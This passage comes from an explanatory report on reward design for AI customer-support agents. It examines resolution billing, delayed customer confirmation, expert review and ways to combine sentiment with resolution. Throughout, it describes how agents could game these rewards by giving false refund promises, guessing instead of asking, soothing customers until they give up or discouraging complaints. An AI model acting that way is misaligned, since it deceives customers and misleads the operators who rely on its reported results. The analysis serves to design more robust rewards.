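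A correction by staff does not necessarily cancel the fee either. In the forum thread *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, bosbeest (2025) complained of paying for wrong answers that colleagues had spotted and corrected before the customer could ask for help. According to a later reply in the thread, only messages from the customer affect the 24-hour clock.

Other vendors have different rules for what counts as a resolution. SparrowDesk also charges for assumed resolutions after 24 hours. Zendesk waits 72 hours and then has a language model read the conversation. Since May 2026, Zendesk has labelled a conversation "verified" if the model judges the request resolved and "contained" if not. Only verified resolutions count against the customer company's paid allowance. Zendesk argues that a conversation that "simply ends" is not a resolution. Its check is stricter than relying on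 the customer's silence, but a convincing promise of a refund could still pass, because the text of the conversation does not show whether the money was sent.

### What giving up is worth

Suppose that customers with solved problems never come back, and that some of those with unsolved problems stay silent too. The company then measures:

measured rate = solved + (1 − solved) × share of unsolved customers who stay silent

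If an agent solves 60 percent of problems, half of the remaining customers give up, and those who give up are counted as resolved, the measured resolution rate is 80 percent. Solving another 10 percent of problems would raise it to 85 percent. Discouraging more customers instead, so that three quarters of those with unsolved problems give up, would raise it to 90 percent without solving any more problems.

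By the same arithmetic, a vendor can earn more from a false reassurance than from the truth. Suppose an agent falsely tells 100 customers with a double charge that their refund is on its way, and all of them leave content. It tells another 100 about a five-day claim, and 30 of them ask for a person. After 24 hours, the vendor has earned $99 from the first group and $69.30 from the second. The false reassurance earns more unless at least 30 of the customers who heard it return to the same conversation.

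Intercom's rule about clarifying questions adds another distortion. If a customer never responds after Fin guesses at an answer, Intercom counts a resolution and charges a fee, but it does neither if Fin asked a clarifying question. This makes sense for billing, since a question alone doesn't solve the customer's problem, but an agent rewarded by the same rule would learn to guess instead of asking.

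The definition that sets a vendor's fee becomes a training reward only if the vendor also uses it to train its agent. VentureBeat reports that Intercom trained its model Fin Apex 1.0 by reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes, partly to teach it to recognize when a customer is still frustrated. The article does not specify whether silence counted as success in that training. It gives resolution rates of 73.1 percent for Apex and 71.1 percent for GPT-5.4. If those rates include assumed resolutions, Apex's two-point advantage could come from solving more problems or from more customers giving up. For the next version, Intercom's *Fin's CX Model Suite* reports 8.6 percent more confirmed resolutions, which is better evidence because silence does not count as confirmation.

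There is little evidence on how often customers who stop replying still have their problem. One user in evidueMaker's thread had audited Fin at a company with about 2,000 conversations a month and typically found only a handful of false resolutions. In most of them, Fin gave a good answer that the customer didn't follow or didn't like. But such an audit can easily miss people who read a plausible answer, failed to fix the problem and never wrote again.

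A company can estimate that number by contacting a random sample of silent customers. If a quarter still have the problem, the reward for silence should be 0.75 instead of 1. The company should estimate the number separately for different kinds of reply, because nearly all the customers who stay silent after a false promise of a refund will still be missing their money.

### Asking the customer

A customer's confirmation is better evidence than silence, but its value depends on when the company asks for it and how it interprets the answer. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) examines how software interprets replies to such questions. In one example, the agent explained that only a person could unlock a customer's card and asked whether that was what she was looking for. She wrote "Yes please", and Intercom's language model classified this as positive feedback on the answer.

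Intercom had a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, label 5,000 such exchanges. By those labels, about 14 percent of the replies that Intercom's model had labelled positive were not positive feedback, and Intercom's model had missed 23 percent of the negative feedback. These figures measure disagreement between two models, so the true error rates may be different.

How answers are delivered can also change feedback, even when the answers stay the same. In one experiment, Intercom delayed replies from its agent Fin by 5 to 20 seconds in a tenth of conversations. According to The Experimentation Edge, a podcast about such experiments, positive feedback went up, probably because a short pause makes the agent seem to be doing real work. An agent rewarded for confirmations could learn similar tricks.

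It would be better to ask the customer about a fact, and to ask later. Ten days after the chat, the shop could ask whether her $80 has arrived. Reply A would then fail, much as bad shopping advice did in the RLHS experiment once buyers knew the outcome. Osmundsen (2026), in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, similarly notes that a customer using Fin may confirm an answer and later find out that it was wrong.

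Few people respond to a late question. If 8 percent do, 1,000 contacts produce 80 answers. The company should treat the other 920 as unknown, because counting them as successes would again reward the agent when customers stay silent. An agent that learned who tends to respond could give those customers better service, so the company should choose whom to ask at random and not tell the agent whom it chose.

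### Effort, reversals and complaints

In an effort survey, customers rate how easy it was to get their problem solved, for example from 1 to 7. Subtracting 1 from the rating and dividing by 6 gives a reward between 0 and 1. The survey captures failures that record checks miss, such as making a customer explain the same charge to three people.

Immediately after the chat, though, a false reassurance looks like the easiest service, since the customer sends one message and gets a promise. The measure also discourages questions that lead to the right diagnosis, and favours refunds without checks. These problems shrink if the company surveys customers once the outcome is known and uses the score only to compare contacts where the problem was solved.

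To account for problems that appear later, the agent could lose a point for each reversal or justified complaint within 90 days. A reversal is an event that undoes the agent's work, such as a bank taking back a payment after a dispute or the shop cancelling a refund it should never have made. Reversals can reveal needless concessions that customer-based measures miss, because a customer who gets an undeserved refund has no reason to report it.

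Reversals and complaints are slow and rare. If one in a hundred customers with an unsolved problem complains formally, 1,000 failures produce only 10 complaints. An agent could reduce the count by soothing people or by not telling them how to complain. Counting every complaint would also penalise correct refusals, so someone has to decide which were justified. Reversals and complaints are therefore more useful as a penalty for serious mistakes than as the main reward.

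### Expert review

An expert who reads the conversation and checks the records can judge most of what the other measures miss, including whether a refusal was correct and whether the agent told the truth. But this review is slow. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts spent 89 hours on 496 tasks from four tests, or about 10.8 minutes per task. At that rate, reviewing Potteiger's 70,450 support conversations would take nearly 12,700 hours.

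Reviewing a random sample of 300 conversations is feasible, since it would take about 54 hours. If 20 percent of them were failures, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. The sample would be large enough to check whether a less time-consuming measure is reliable, but far too small to train an agent on directly.

Reviewers who read only the transcript can be misled by a convincing performance, as the people who rated service conversations for *GAUGE* were. A language model is a cheaper reviewer but can be inconsistent. One of the tests that Vaghasiya and colleagues audited uses a language model as its judge, and its scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent across 23 runs of the same setup. Some of that spread came from the agent, which also behaved differently each time. Experts disagreed with that test's verdicts in 29 of 95 tasks.

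### The double charge under each measure

The table compares reply A, which falsely promises a refund, with reply B, which opens a claim and explains the wait. It assumes that a valid claim pays out within five days.

| Measure | When the result arrives | A: false reassurance | B: opened claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of her next message | Seconds | High (0.8) | Low (0.1) |
| A claim or refund exists in the records | End of chat | Fails | Passes |
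| The bank confirms the refund | Day 10 | Fails | Passes |
| She stays silent for 24 hours | Day 1 | Passes | Passes unless she asks for a person |
| No repeat contact on any channel | Day 7 | Passes only if she gives up or waits | Usually passes |
| She confirms that the chat helped | End of chat | Usually passes | Uncertain |
| She confirms that the money arrived | Day 10 | Fails | Passes |
| She reports little effort | End of chat | Usually passes | Uncertain |
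| No reversal or complaint | Day 90 | Passes unless she takes action | Usually passes |
| An expert checks the chat and the records | Days or weeks | Fails | Passes |

The check for a claim is the only measure available by the end of the chat that clearly favours B. A shop could use it as an early reward, then correct the reward once the bank confirms the payment. Without that correction, the agent could learn to open claims that never pay out.

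A company that retrains its agent once a month can wait ten days for results without much trouble. The wait is a bigger problem with methods that learn from the agent's latest behaviour, because the company has to keep each version in service until its results arrive.

### Keeping emotion in use

None of the record checks measures how the agent treated the customer. To measure that, a company can still use detected emotion in several ways that give priority to resolving the customer's problem.

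The simplest is a **weighted sum**, as in the double-charge example but with the weight, v, on sentiment:

reward = resolution + v × sentiment

Resolution counts as 1 or 0, and moving a customer from −1 to +1 on the sentiment scale adds 2v to the reward. With v at 0.2, a reply that improves the customer's mood by that full range still increases the agent's expected reward if it lowers the chance of resolution by less than 40 percentage points. A small weight is enough for reply B to score highest, but other replies may improve mood enough to outweigh a lower chance of resolution. The best evidence for this approach is LUSTER's combined reward, which avoided the loss of task success that sentiment alone caused in one model but did not clearly beat a reward for success alone.

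A company could instead set a **minimum level of sentiment** and maximise resolution subject to it:

maximise average resolution, with average sentiment ≥ s

During training, this becomes:

reward = resolution + λ × (sentiment − s)

The training program raises λ while average sentiment is below the minimum s, and lowers it towards zero once sentiment is above s. The agent then gains nothing from raising sentiment further. Gao and colleagues use the same form of penalty for Meituan's voucher budget, with a maximum cost instead of a minimum sentiment. Their results suggest that a program can adjust such a penalty, but Gao and colleagues do not test a minimum for sentiment.

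Setting the floor too high means fewer problems get solved. Reply B has an average sentiment of 0.1 and solves 90 percent of problems. With a floor of 0.1, the agent can use B every time. With a floor of 0.2, it has to give reply A to one customer in seven, and the share of solved problems falls to about 78 percent. If honest service can't reach the floor, the agent has to placate people, so a company should base the floor on the sentiment of customers who received correct service, including correct refusals.

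A **gate** pays for good tone only if the agent solved the problem:

reward = resolution × (1 + v × tone)

Here tone runs from 0 to 1. If v is 0.5 and the shop converts sentiment to this scale, reply A earns 0.07 on average and reply B earns 1.15. A pleasant tone can't make up for an unsolved case. The τ-bench score has a similar structure because it multiplies its two checks. Meta's researchers proposed rewarding hearts only for sufficiently helpful replies, which is close to a gate.

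Vaghasiya and colleagues scored agents with a gate, in which a language model judges qualities such as communication only if the agent first passes a check of the records. In 420 evaluations, the result matched the experts' verdict 95.5 percent of the time, and the test never passed an agent that the experts had failed. This supports checking the records first but provides little evidence about tone. Agents passed the record checks in 348 evaluations and the whole test in 346, so the language model's judgement changed at most two results. The researchers did not train an agent on these scores.

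A gate also gives the agent no reason to be polite when it cannot solve the problem. To avoid this, the company has to count a correct refusal or a prompt transfer to the right person as a success. The gate works only if the company measures resolution accurately. If 24 hours of silence from the customer counts as resolution, reply A gets the full bonus for tone.

The remaining option is to use emotion **only for detection**. The reward is resolution alone, and a separate rule decides when to call in a person:

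call in a person if (chance that the person solves it − chance that the agent does) × value of a solution > cost of the transfer

Suppose a solved problem is worth $20 to the shop and transferring the customer to a person costs $6. If the person has a 90 percent chance of solving the problem and the agent has a 70 percent chance, the expected gain is only $4, which is less than the cost of the transfer. If the customer's growing frustration lowers the estimate for the agent to 50 percent, the expected gain rises to $8 and the transfer is worthwhile. In the Alibaba experiment, detected frustration was linked to repeat contacts, which offers some support for using frustration in this estimate.

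Emotion scores can help reviewers choose which contacts to check, starting with those where the detected emotion conflicts with the records. Reviewers also need a random sample to find customers who were pleased with a false promise.

A transfer rule can still make the reward depend on emotion. Fin transfers customers when it detects frustration, and Intercom earns no fee for those conversations. If an agent's training reward worked the same way, the agent would get no reward when a customer sounded frustrated, but would get one when a customer stayed calm and then gave up. Training would again favor soothing people, even though the reward formula includes no emotion score. A company can remove that incentive by scoring a transferred conversation on whether the human agent solves the problem.
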